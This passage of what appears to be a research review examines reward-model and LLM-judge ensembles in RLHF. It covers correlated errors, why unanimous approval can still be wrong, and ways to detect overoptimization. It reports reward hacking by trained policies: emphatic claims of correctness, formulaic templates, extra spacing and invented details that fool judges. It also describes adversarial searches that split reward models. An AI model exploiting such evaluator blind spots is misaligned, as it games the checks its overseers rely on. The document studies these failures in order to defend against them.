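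Random guessing is a generous baseline, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and a few questions have faulty answer keys. The trend with accuracy is therefore more informative than the 60% itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

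similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. The researchers compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and similarity still rose with capability. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

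Other studies examine panels of language models that act as judges, a setting closer to reward modelling. They summarize a panel by its effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The reference answers were majority votes of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones on this task and about 2.0 on a preference benchmark.

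Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than across them, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Small panels of human annotators were roughly twice as independent as the models, according to an estimate that treats annotators as interchangeable.

Kohli also found that agreement among the nine judges was far weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among nine independent judges would be. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Disagreement was still a warning sign, since the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

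*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found correlated errors in newer models too. On 400 preference pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five small open models were less accurate, at 63%, and less correlated, at about 0.2. Preference training alone does not seem to explain the correlation, because fine-tuning three small models as judges with reinforcement learning lowered it slightly.

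A figure such as 2.2 effective votes does not carry over to an ensemble of reward models trained on one dataset. These judges answer written instructions, they learned from different and mostly undisclosed preference data, and the researchers tested them on fixed items instead of on outputs optimized to fool them. Hossain and colleagues came closer to a typical ensemble when they trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second seed to the panel raised its effective number of votes by only 0.11.

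*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* estimates that four actual reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones on responses from two small language models. That figure may be too low because the study measured error against another learned reward model, and any mistake by that reference model looks like an error shared by all four.

### How far more diverse members help

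One can fairly argue that these results show a problem with poorly chosen members rather than with ensembles in general. Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles outperformed their fine-tuning ensembles, and outperformed single models by a wider margin. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product labels for online shops using 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed every individual judge.

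In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, averaging five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems raised the share of correct choices by a modest 2.8 percentage points over the average single model. This conflicts with the results for Kohli's panel, which roughly equalled its best member on one dataset and did worse on the others. The difference may be due partly to the tasks and partly to how much weaker the other members were than the best one.

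A more diverse panel can also be less accurate than a few strong models. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open ones were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was correct on 91.5% of pairs, up from 90.0%, but the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested.

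A weaker member could help detect where the human data stops constraining the reward by disagreeing with stronger members where they share a bias, even if including it makes the average less accurate. These studies measured how well panels choose, but none tested whether a mixed panel disagrees more on the responses that an optimizer produces. A weak member also disagrees when it is wrong, and penalizing responses for that disagreement would discourage good ones.

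Mixing model families does little to reduce errors that come from the labels, since every member still fits them. Changing the comparisons is more promising for these errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with exaggerated length, jargon or a similar feature was labeled worse. After further fine-tuning on these pairs, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%, with little change in their general accuracy.

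## What can an optimizer exploit when the models agree?

When every member of an ensemble overrates the same response, the error can be neither removed by averaging their scores nor detected by measuring their disagreement. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) work out how much error can go undetected in this way and how much of it an optimizer can exploit.

### Shared and individual error

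With all the scores on the same scale, and without the constant that each model is free to add for a prompt, the earlier split of member k's score can be written as

r_k = q + c + u_k

where q is the response's true quality, c the shared error and u_k the member's individual error. Suppose that these errors average zero over the starting policy's responses and are independent of one another. The error of the average score then has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/K. Subtracting the average from each member's score cancels both q and c, so the expected disagreement, here the variance of the members' scores (dividing by K), is Var(u) · (K − 1)/K.

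Let σ² be the error variance of a single model and ρ the correlation between two models' errors. The shared part of the variance is ρσ² and the individual part is (1 − ρ)σ², so

error variance of the average = σ² · [1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K]

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

These two quantities add up to σ². If single models stay equally accurate, any change that lowers the members' disagreement therefore makes their average worse by the same amount. For five models with σ² = 1:

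| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the ensemble looks much more certain than at 0, but the error variance of its average is more than three times as large.

The last column is the measure that Kohli used for panels of judges:

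effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, a hundred models count as 1.66 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that above 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The error variance of their average never falls below 0.6. For nine judges with an average correlation of about 0.39, the formula gives Kohli's figure of about 2.2.

Disagreement would be a good signal if the correlation between the models' errors were the same for every kind of response and only σ² varied, because it would then rise in proportion to the error variance of the average. If the correlation varies too, the same disagreement can go with very different error variances. A disagreement of 0.32 goes with an error variance of 0.08 where errors are uncorrelated, and with 0.68 where their correlation is 0.6.

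### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

A more sophisticated statistic than the variance would not solve the problem. Let h be any function of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Now add h to the true quality and subtract it from the shared error:

(q + h) + (c − h) + u_k = q + c + u_k

Every member gives every response the same score as before, although both the true quality and the error have changed. Any statistic of the scores, such as their average, minimum, spread or correlation, is therefore also unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the shared error cannot be identified from the scores without outside evidence or further assumptions. The proof holds for any number of models and scored responses.

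For example, suppose five models all score answers written as lists about 2 points above equally informative answers in plain prose. The scores would be the same whether readers really prefer lists that much or are indifferent and all five models share an error of about 2 points.

Methods that rely on disagreement have to fill this gap with an assumption. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that a function of the uncertainty bounds the reward error. If that bound is small wherever the models agree, the assumption rules out large shared errors. Coste and colleagues state a weaker condition for using the lowest score in an ensemble, that at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, but we cannot tell from the scores whether it holds.

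The limit applies to finding errors, not to finding where the data stop constraining the reward. In case (b), hidden disagreement, a developer could in principle find another reward that fits the data but contradicts the ensemble, even without knowing which is right. But the ensemble's own scores don't show that such a reward exists.

### How much error search can find

Best-of-n picks the response with the highest average score, so it tends to pick one with a large positive error. Let v be the error variance of the average, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. For any positive λ,

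E[largest of n errors] ≤ (1/λ) · log Σ E[exp(λ · error)] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all n exponentials. The second uses the assumption about large errors. Choosing λ = √(2 log n / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

expected overstatement of the selected response ≤ √(2v log n)

| Five models with σ² = 1 | Bound at n = 16 | Bound at n = 1,000 |
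|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Correlation 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Searching about 60 times as many responses raises the bound by less than 60%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, on average, the selected response is worse than the best of the n responses by at most twice that bound.

Errors of this kind cannot explain overoptimization, so their slow growth offers limited reassurance. Suppose that true quality also follows a normal distribution with variance 1, independent of the errors, and that the errors have a correlation of 0.6 across models. The expected true quality of the response with the highest average score is 1.4 above the mean at n = 16 and 2.5 at n = 1,000. The errors reduce the gain from searching, but more search still improves true quality. Gao and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that the fall in their gold scores must come from something other than well-behaved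 noise.

Reinforcement learning can break the assumptions behind the bound. The bound extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the next response's error averages zero given everything the search has found so far. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that score well by mistake. Suppose the models overrate every list by 2 points and the starting policy writes a list 5% of the time. If training makes every response a list, the average error rises by 1.9 points before best-of-n selects anything.

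This shift can also disappear from measurements of variance. Once every response is a list, the 2-point error is the same for all of them, so it adds nothing to the variance or correlation of the errors. A developer who measured only those quantities on the new policy's responses would conclude that the shared error had gone away. Afrin and Shihab explicitly exclude unrestricted policy training from their guarantee.

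### What a disagreement penalty leaves open

A disagreement penalty makes individual errors less profitable for the optimizer but leaves shared errors as profitable as before. Suppose a policy can produce three responses, and five models score them as follows:

| Response | True quality | Five scores | Average | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
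| Fools one model | 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | −6 |
| Fools every model | 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An optimizer that maximizes the models' average reward picks the response that fools one model. Penalizing disagreement between the models rules out that response, but the optimizer then picks the one that fools every model, which is just as worthless. A stronger penalty doesn't change this choice, because the models agree on that response.

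Low disagreement is therefore weaker evidence that a score is accurate after training with a penalty on disagreement than before. For a randomly chosen response, agreement may be decent evidence of accuracy. But a policy trained to produce high scores and agreement will produce both, whether the responses are good or the models share an error.

Disagreement often rises during optimization, but whether it does depends largely on the objective. Eisenstein and colleagues found growing disagreement for policies that were each trained against a single reward model and so could exploit that model's individual errors. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, the policy maximized an ensemble's average score, and the paper describes it as quickly finding responses that some members overrate but others do not. Neither objective penalizes disagreement. When Coste and colleagues added a variance penalty, disagreement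 barely rose.

Shared error and disagreement can also grow together, as they did for the five models that extended a length bonus too far. Rising disagreement is then a useful warning that the policy is producing outputs unlike those in the human data, though it understates the error. Flat disagreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if the training objective penalized disagreement.

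### Attacks that rely on disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested when disagreement between reward models indicates low quality. They trained two eight-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying only the random seed for the data order. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05. They then trained a policy to write responses that the first model scored above the starting policy's average and the second scored very low. On those responses, the correlation was −0.70.

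The second figure partly reflects how the attack works. The first model gave both sets of responses similar scores, so greater disagreement on the attack set mostly meant that the second model scored it lower. The second model was trained on the gold labels, so its low scores should be informative. The result shows that disagreement can expose bad responses when one model still gives them low scores, which is case (a).

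The same method worked on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed that the attacked model had preferred the worse response in 79% to 100% of the test pairs. Attacks on one of the models transferred weakly to others, and attacks on the other two did not transfer to each other. Because the method looked for responses that a second model scored low, this low transfer is weak evidence that large reward models make mostly errors that other models don't share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can miss responses that every model overrates.

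### An ensemble whose reward rose as accuracy fell

The most direct evidence on shared errors comes from language models used as judges. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. A judge read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log of the probability that the judge gave to "Yes". No judge saw the true answer.

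When the policy served as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with the true answers. But after much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to write formulaic solutions with emphatic statements that they were correct.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four judges: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse occurred, with accuracy improving and then falling while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy again found templates that most of the judges scored highly.

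Averaging logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31, whereas the ordinary average is 0.75. A low probability from a single judge could therefore have reduced the reward considerably. However, one of the four judges was the policy, which changed during training. The experiment also did not measure disagreement between the judges or test a penalty for it.

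Showing the judge the true answer in 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse when the policy judged itself, and accuracy was stable with 10%. The logarithm may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a trick raises the probability of "Yes" for wrong answers from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge is shown the true answer in 1% of prompts and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.00001 there, the trick lowers the reward by about 11.5 on those prompts, or 0.115 averaged over all prompts, which is slightly more than the gain.

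### Unanimous approval of wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to testing whether high reward, agreement and low quality can occur together. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model answered GSM8K questions in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model judged the answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but accuracy had not improved.

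Zhou then had judges from the Llama and Gemma families examine the same answers. The table shows how often all three families accepted an answer. Its last row comes from a separate experiment in which the policy trained on a combination of the three judges that accepts an answer only if every judge does. The last column, calculated from the other two, assumes that 20% of all answers are correct.

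| Policy | Correct answers accepted by all three | Wrong answers accepted by all three | Share of unanimously accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 44% | 30% |
| Trained against the Qwen judge | 64% | 55% | 22% |
| Trained against all three | 79% | 73% | 21% |

Unanimous approval was modest evidence that an answer was correct before training, but almost none after the policy was trained against all three judges. The share of wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%, so the policy had not merely learned quirks of the original three.

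Zhou also proves a result that covers many ways of combining judges. It assumes that each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible the answer looks, and that the judges decide independently at any given level of plausibility. It also assumes that one more acceptance can never turn an accepted answer into a rejected one. Under these assumptions, making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the combined error rate and will usually raise it. The proof does not cover a variance penalty, because one more acceptance can increase disagreement. But if all three judges accept a wrong answer, their verdicts have zero variance, so the penalty has no effect.

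Correlated errors explain only part of the unanimity. After training against the Qwen judge, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers. If their decisions had been independent, they would still have agreed in accepting about 497, because training had made each judge accept wrong answers so often. As in the example where every response becomes a list, the main change was in the average error, which a correlation between judges does not measure.

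These judges followed instructions and were not fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons, so their acceptance rates may not carry over to reward models. The experiment also deliberately kept accuracy low. When the policy could reason before answering, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points, and there was no such gap on a test of factual questions. Three of five training runs with a Gemma policy showed the effect. The failure also depended on how the judge worked. The Qwen judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer but did not have to commit to one first, and 1.2% when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the policy's.

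*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) suggests that a larger proportion of a stronger judge's exploitable errors may be shared with other models. Tricks that worked on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge transferred little to a Llama judge, whereas tricks found against Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters partly transferred. The figures for the largest judge include some correct answers that it misread, so they may overstate the transfer. Larger judges were also harder to fool overall. Both findings would make sense if better judges mainly make fewer errors unique to them, leaving a higher proportion that other models share.

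For this reason, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends judging a panel by how well its members agree, whether exploits transfer between them, and how good the resulting work is.

### Measuring shared error from outside

Since the members' scores cannot reveal an error they all share, a developer needs an outside measure of quality. If that measure is a single stronger reward model, its own mistakes look like errors shared by all the members. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise with variance τ² in the outside measure adds τ² to the apparent shared error and leaves the disagreement among members unchanged.

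Their remedy uses two outside measures, which they call anchors. Let e be the error of the ensemble's average, and let η₁ and η₂ be the anchors' errors. The ensemble's apparent error is e − η₁ against the first anchor and e − η₂ against the second. If all three errors average zero and are uncorrelated, then

average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) = average of e²

Using two anchors keeps their errors from inflating the estimate of error variance. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, a single anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two anchors gave 0.623.

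The researchers also turned this estimate into a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how far the selected response can be overrated. They tested it on 80 GSM8K questions with two answers each. One anchor was an exact check of the final answer, and the other was an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017 for scores from 0 to 1, but the allowance for the small sample was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of models, scoring rules and search sizes, the guaranteed limit was no tighter than the limit the scale already imposes. A useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

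The same audit compared rules for combining five reward models from three families. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions, and each rule picked one answer per question. Forty-four of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32.

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on separate data | 9 |
| Average | 12 |
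| Minimum | 13 |
| Average minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Average weighted to reduce correlated errors | 13 |
| CARE, a statistical model of shared errors | 11 |

Using the penalty produced one more correct answer than using the plain average, and none of the differences from the average was statistically reliable. The modest gain of five models over the average single model was statistically reliable, and the five also overrated their chosen answers less. But the test was small and only about 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so the results can't rule out that a penalty would be useful with a stronger policy.

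A separate comparison suggests that averaging reward models reduces inflated scores more than it improves the choice of response. Using four reward models instead of one cut the overestimate of the selected response's score by 33% with one small language model and 46% with another. The loss in quality relative to the best available response fell by only 10% and 16%. Quality was measured by a held-out reward model, and the single model and the panel of four differed in more than the number of models.

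Math problems have an exact answer to check against, but most open-ended requests do not. Afrin and Shihab found that the rankings of two held-out reward models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two models with a correlation of −0.21 cannot both have a rank correlation above about 0.63 with true quality, so at least one of them would be a doubtful standard for measuring the ensemble's errors.

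## Which other signals can show that the data no longer constrain the reward?

A response that every reward model in an ensemble overrates can still be unlike anything people have judged. Its distance from the judged responses is therefore a possible warning that doesn't depend on disagreement between the models. Developers can also search for responses that a reward model misjudges, or collect new judgments outside the fixed dataset.

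### Distance in a compressed feature space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure distance inside a reward model of their own design, InfoRM. Before computing a score, InfoRM passes each response through an information bottleneck, a list of 128 or 256 noisy numbers. The network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each number, and the score depends on a random draw from that distribution. Training minimizes

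−log σ(score gap) + β · Σ ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

The first term is the usual loss on human comparisons. The second adds up the KL divergence of each number's distribution from a standard normal, for both responses. The divergence is zero for a number that is pure noise (m = 0, s = 1). With β = 0.1, the value that worked best, a number with m = 2 and s = 1 adds 0.2 to the loss. Training keeps such a number only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to offset this increase.

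To measure distance, the researchers run the starting policy's responses through InfoRM and compute the average μ and covariance matrix Σ of their features. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response with features z is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the average, relative to normal variation. Suppose ordinary responses vary independently in two features, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A response that differs from the average by one unit in only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while the same difference in only the second gives a distance of 10.

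If ordinary features follow a normal distribution, the researchers can calculate the distance that only 1% of ordinary responses would exceed and flag any response beyond it. With 128 features, a typical distance is about 11.3 and the threshold is about 13.0. The share of flagged responses then serves as an alarm during training.

Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as reward hacking if it was severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. These responses were much further from the starting policy's responses than normal ones were. The share of responses flagged for their distance stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as hacking appeared. Stopping training when this share rose gave better policies than a KL penalty did, even when an ordinary reward model supplied the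 reward.

The researchers also subtracted 0.1 · D from InfoRM's reward. The table shows how often the resulting policy won and lost against alternatives for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| InfoRM with distance penalty against | Helpfulness prompts: wins / losses | Harmlessness prompts: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 6.4% |
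| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 66.3% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Ensemble average minus variance penalty | 50.3% / 15.9% | 56.5% / 10.8% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| InfoRM alone | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |

The last row isolates the effect of the distance penalty. It made little difference on helpfulness prompts, so most of the advantage there came from the bottleneck. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking, the penalty clearly helped.

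The distance penalty also reduced the share of flagged responses, but this is weak evidence that it reduced hacking. Training against any measure tends to improve it, just as penalizing disagreement reduces disagreement. The GPT-4 judgments are better evidence because the policy was not trained against them.

### Is distance a form of pessimism?

Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism. For a linear reward, the lowest plausible score of a response is its estimated score minus a multiple of √(zᵀ S⁻¹ z), where z is the response's feature vector and S sums the outer products of the feature differences between compared responses. If those responses are independent draws from the starting policy and their features average zero, S is about twice the same sum over the features of single responses. Replacing S with that sum and measuring z from the average μ gives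 the distance penalty.

These assumptions are doubtful in the experiments. The comparisons came from existing Anthropic datasets instead of the starting policies, and InfoRM computes its score with a small neural network instead of a linear layer. Two responses to the same prompt are also not independent, since they often share a topic or tone. The replacement therefore treats familiar features as constrained, though they may not be.

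A more basic objection is that distance detects novelty, not error. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking. The link was much clearer in InfoRM's features, but GPT-4 looked for three conspicuous kinds of hacking, none of which covers a fluent answer with one invented fact. A policy that discovers a better way to explain something may also look as unusual as one that discovers an exploit. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, for example, the best Breakout policy was unlike any of the demonstrations.

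Distance can detect case (b), hidden disagreement, because it does not need a second model that avoids the error. But compression can hide the property that the data leave open. In the dataset where every summary has 50 words, length never helps predict a preference, so nothing in training makes the bottleneck keep it. InfoRM would then sensibly give long summaries no bonus, but it would also give a 200-word summary an ordinary distance, although the comparisons contain no evidence about the value of length. In case (c), the wrong value, distance gives no warning if the reward model misjudges familiar responses.

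### Gaussian processes and the KL penalty

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the uncertainty estimate itself depend on distance from the training data. They replace the final linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs. They also use spectral normalization, which limits how much the network's layers can magnify differences between inputs. The uncertainty formula resembles that of a Bayesian last layer, but uses cosines of random combinations of the features instead of the features themselves.

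This changes what happens far from the data. Suppose the data determine the output exactly at one point, and the prior standard deviation is 1.

| Distance from the known point | Share of the learned output that remains | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.99 |

Here the learned value fades as uncertainty returns to its prior level, whereas a linear reward model extends a length bonus indefinitely. This fading addresses one source of shared error, linear extrapolation.

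The network of Xu and colleagues takes both responses as input and predicts the difference between their scores, which avoids the arbitrary constant in single scores. This also makes distance from the training data a better guide to whether the data constrain the reward. A formal and an informal answer may each resemble training responses even when the training data contain no similar comparison between the two. Distance can reveal this only if the network's features preserve the difference in tone.

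Their model, with 8 billion parameters and 6,766 training comparisons, was more uncertain on two public benchmarks than on data like its training data. Its accuracy also fell as uncertainty rose. However, a Gaussian process can raise false alarms, as one did on summaries in Zhang and colleagues' gold-model experiment.

The KL penalty is a cruder measure of distance because it does not account for what a response contains. If training makes a response 100 times as likely, its log ratio is 4.6, whether the response is a clearer explanation or an exploit. A penalty in feature space does not penalize new wording that leaves the features unchanged. This may explain why the distance penalty did much better than the KL penalty on helpfulness prompts.

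### Searching for responses that split the models

Passive disagreement can only flag responses that someone has already generated. The attack that Bukharin and colleagues devised instead searches for responses that split two reward models. If the first model's score is high enough, the attacking policy earns

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), with λ between 8 and 12

Searching for disagreement alone was much less effective. With equal weights instead of a large weight on the second model's score, the share of successful attacks on an eight-billion-parameter reward model fell from 93% to 16%.

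The search found failures in leading reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed most of these attacks, but only 18% to 24% of the pairs produced by overoptimizing a policy against the same models.

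The researchers then added about 1,000 of the bad responses to a reward model's training data, each labelled worse than an ordinary response to the same prompt. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model improved for two to three times as many steps as before. The procedure took 672 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for standard training. The model's score on RewardBench, an ordinary benchmark, barely changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%.

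This search makes case (a), visible disagreement, much easier to find. It cannot find a response that both models overrate, so a failed attack doesn't show that a reward model is sound. It also labels the bad responses automatically, and some of those labels may be wrong.

A more direct way to search for case (b) would be to vary the reward instead of the response. A developer could retrain a reward model on the same comparisons while pushing down its scores for the policy's current responses relative to reference responses. If the new model fit the human data equally well, those data would not determine the scores. But a flexible network could probably lower its score for almost any response and still fit the data, so the result would depend on which alternative rewards the developer considers plausible.

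### Searching for biases that can be described

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to look for general habits instead of individual bad responses. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes features that high-scoring responses seem to share.
2. Another model rewrites responses to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible.
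3. The researchers measure the average change in reward, and ask a strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version is better.
4. The language model proposes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward but the judge prefers the version without it. On Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2, the search found 17 candidate biases, 10 of which were statistically significant on new prompts.

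The most surprising bias was a preference for triple spaces between words, which few people would have thought to test for. The search began with spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40 on average, then moved to repeated words, which lowered the reward by 0.76, and then to extra spaces, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs.

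A more worrying bias appeared in answers to questions about invented events. One candidate bias was towards quotations attributed to a named official without a source, so the researchers tested invented details more generally. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference implies that 93% of labellers would prefer the version with the invented details, but the judge preferred it in only 16% of pairs.

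Because the judge supplies outside evidence, this search can detect both (b) and (c), including errors that every member of an ensemble would share. It does not distinguish (b) from (c), since a bias may come from the labels or from extrapolation. It will also miss biases that the judge shares.

In a separate test with artificial biases, the method rarely proposed features that almost none or almost all of the sampled responses had. The cost of calls to the judge limited the study to one family of reward models. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn to exploit a bias such as triple spacing, because the policy starts so far from that behaviour.

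Other results suggest that such searches are needed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that problems with length, flattery of the user and overconfidence persisted across five high-quality reward models. An ensemble of similar models might therefore agree on these errors.

Finding a bias can also help repair it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected biases from only 50 scored pairs, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model itself to guide the search for biases, without a prepared list. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) converts a reward model into readable scoring criteria, which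 people can inspect for unwanted preferences.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A strong judge is too slow to examine every response during training, so Xu and colleagues used one only for comparisons where their Gaussian-process uncertainty estimate was high. They used the reward model for the rest. Their judge was DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before answering. As a control, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen comparisons.

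The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons. In its hard subset, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

| Comparisons sent to the judge | All comparisons | Hard subset | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 44.9% | 518 seconds |
| 44%, chosen at random | 77.1% | 59.1% | 2,615 seconds |
| 44%, the most uncertain | 81.9% | 65.3% | 3,007 seconds |
| All | 88.1% | 78.9% | 5,642 seconds |

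Uncertainty was useful for choosing which comparisons to send to the judge, but it missed some of the reward model's errors. On the hard subset, judging every comparison raised accuracy by 34.0 percentage points, while judging only the most uncertain ones raised it by 20.4. The other 13.6 points came from comparisons on which the reward model was confident.

The benefit for trained policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the policy's win rate rose from 28.1% without the judge to 29.8% when 18% of comparisons, chosen by uncertainty, were sent to it. Sending a similar number chosen at random gave 28.5%. Sending about 6% at random gave 26.5%, which is lower than without the judge, so differences of one or two points may be noise.

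Selecting by uncertainty does not always beat random selection by much. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of outside labels across prompts. Choosing prompts by the gap between a judge's scores achieved only 5% of the best possible gain, because a small gap can mean that the prompt is hard. Asking the judge for confidence intervals and choosing the prompts with the widest ones raised this to 26%. The paper calls random allocation a strong baseline.

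Using uncertainty to decide which comparisons go to a judge still misses errors that the reward models share. If every reward model overrates a response and the uncertainty estimate is low, the comparison never reaches the judge, so a better judge wouldn't help. As a policy learns to produce responses that the reward models confidently overrate, the rule may send fewer comparisons to the judge while quality falls.

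### Random checks and fresh labels

Checking a random sample avoids this problem because every output is equally likely to be selected, whatever its score or uncertainty. If 1% of a policy's outputs have a certain fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A fault in one output in 10,000 would require about 30,000 checks for the same chance, so random checks are poor at finding rare but serious faults. They are much better at finding patterns that are common in a policy's outputs, which reward optimization tends to produce.

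A random sample can also measure overoptimization directly. Suppose people compare 200 of the policy's responses with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. The reward model predicts that they will prefer the new responses 90% of the time, but they prefer them only 55% of the time. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the 35-point gap. This test works even if a hundred reward models all predict 90%.

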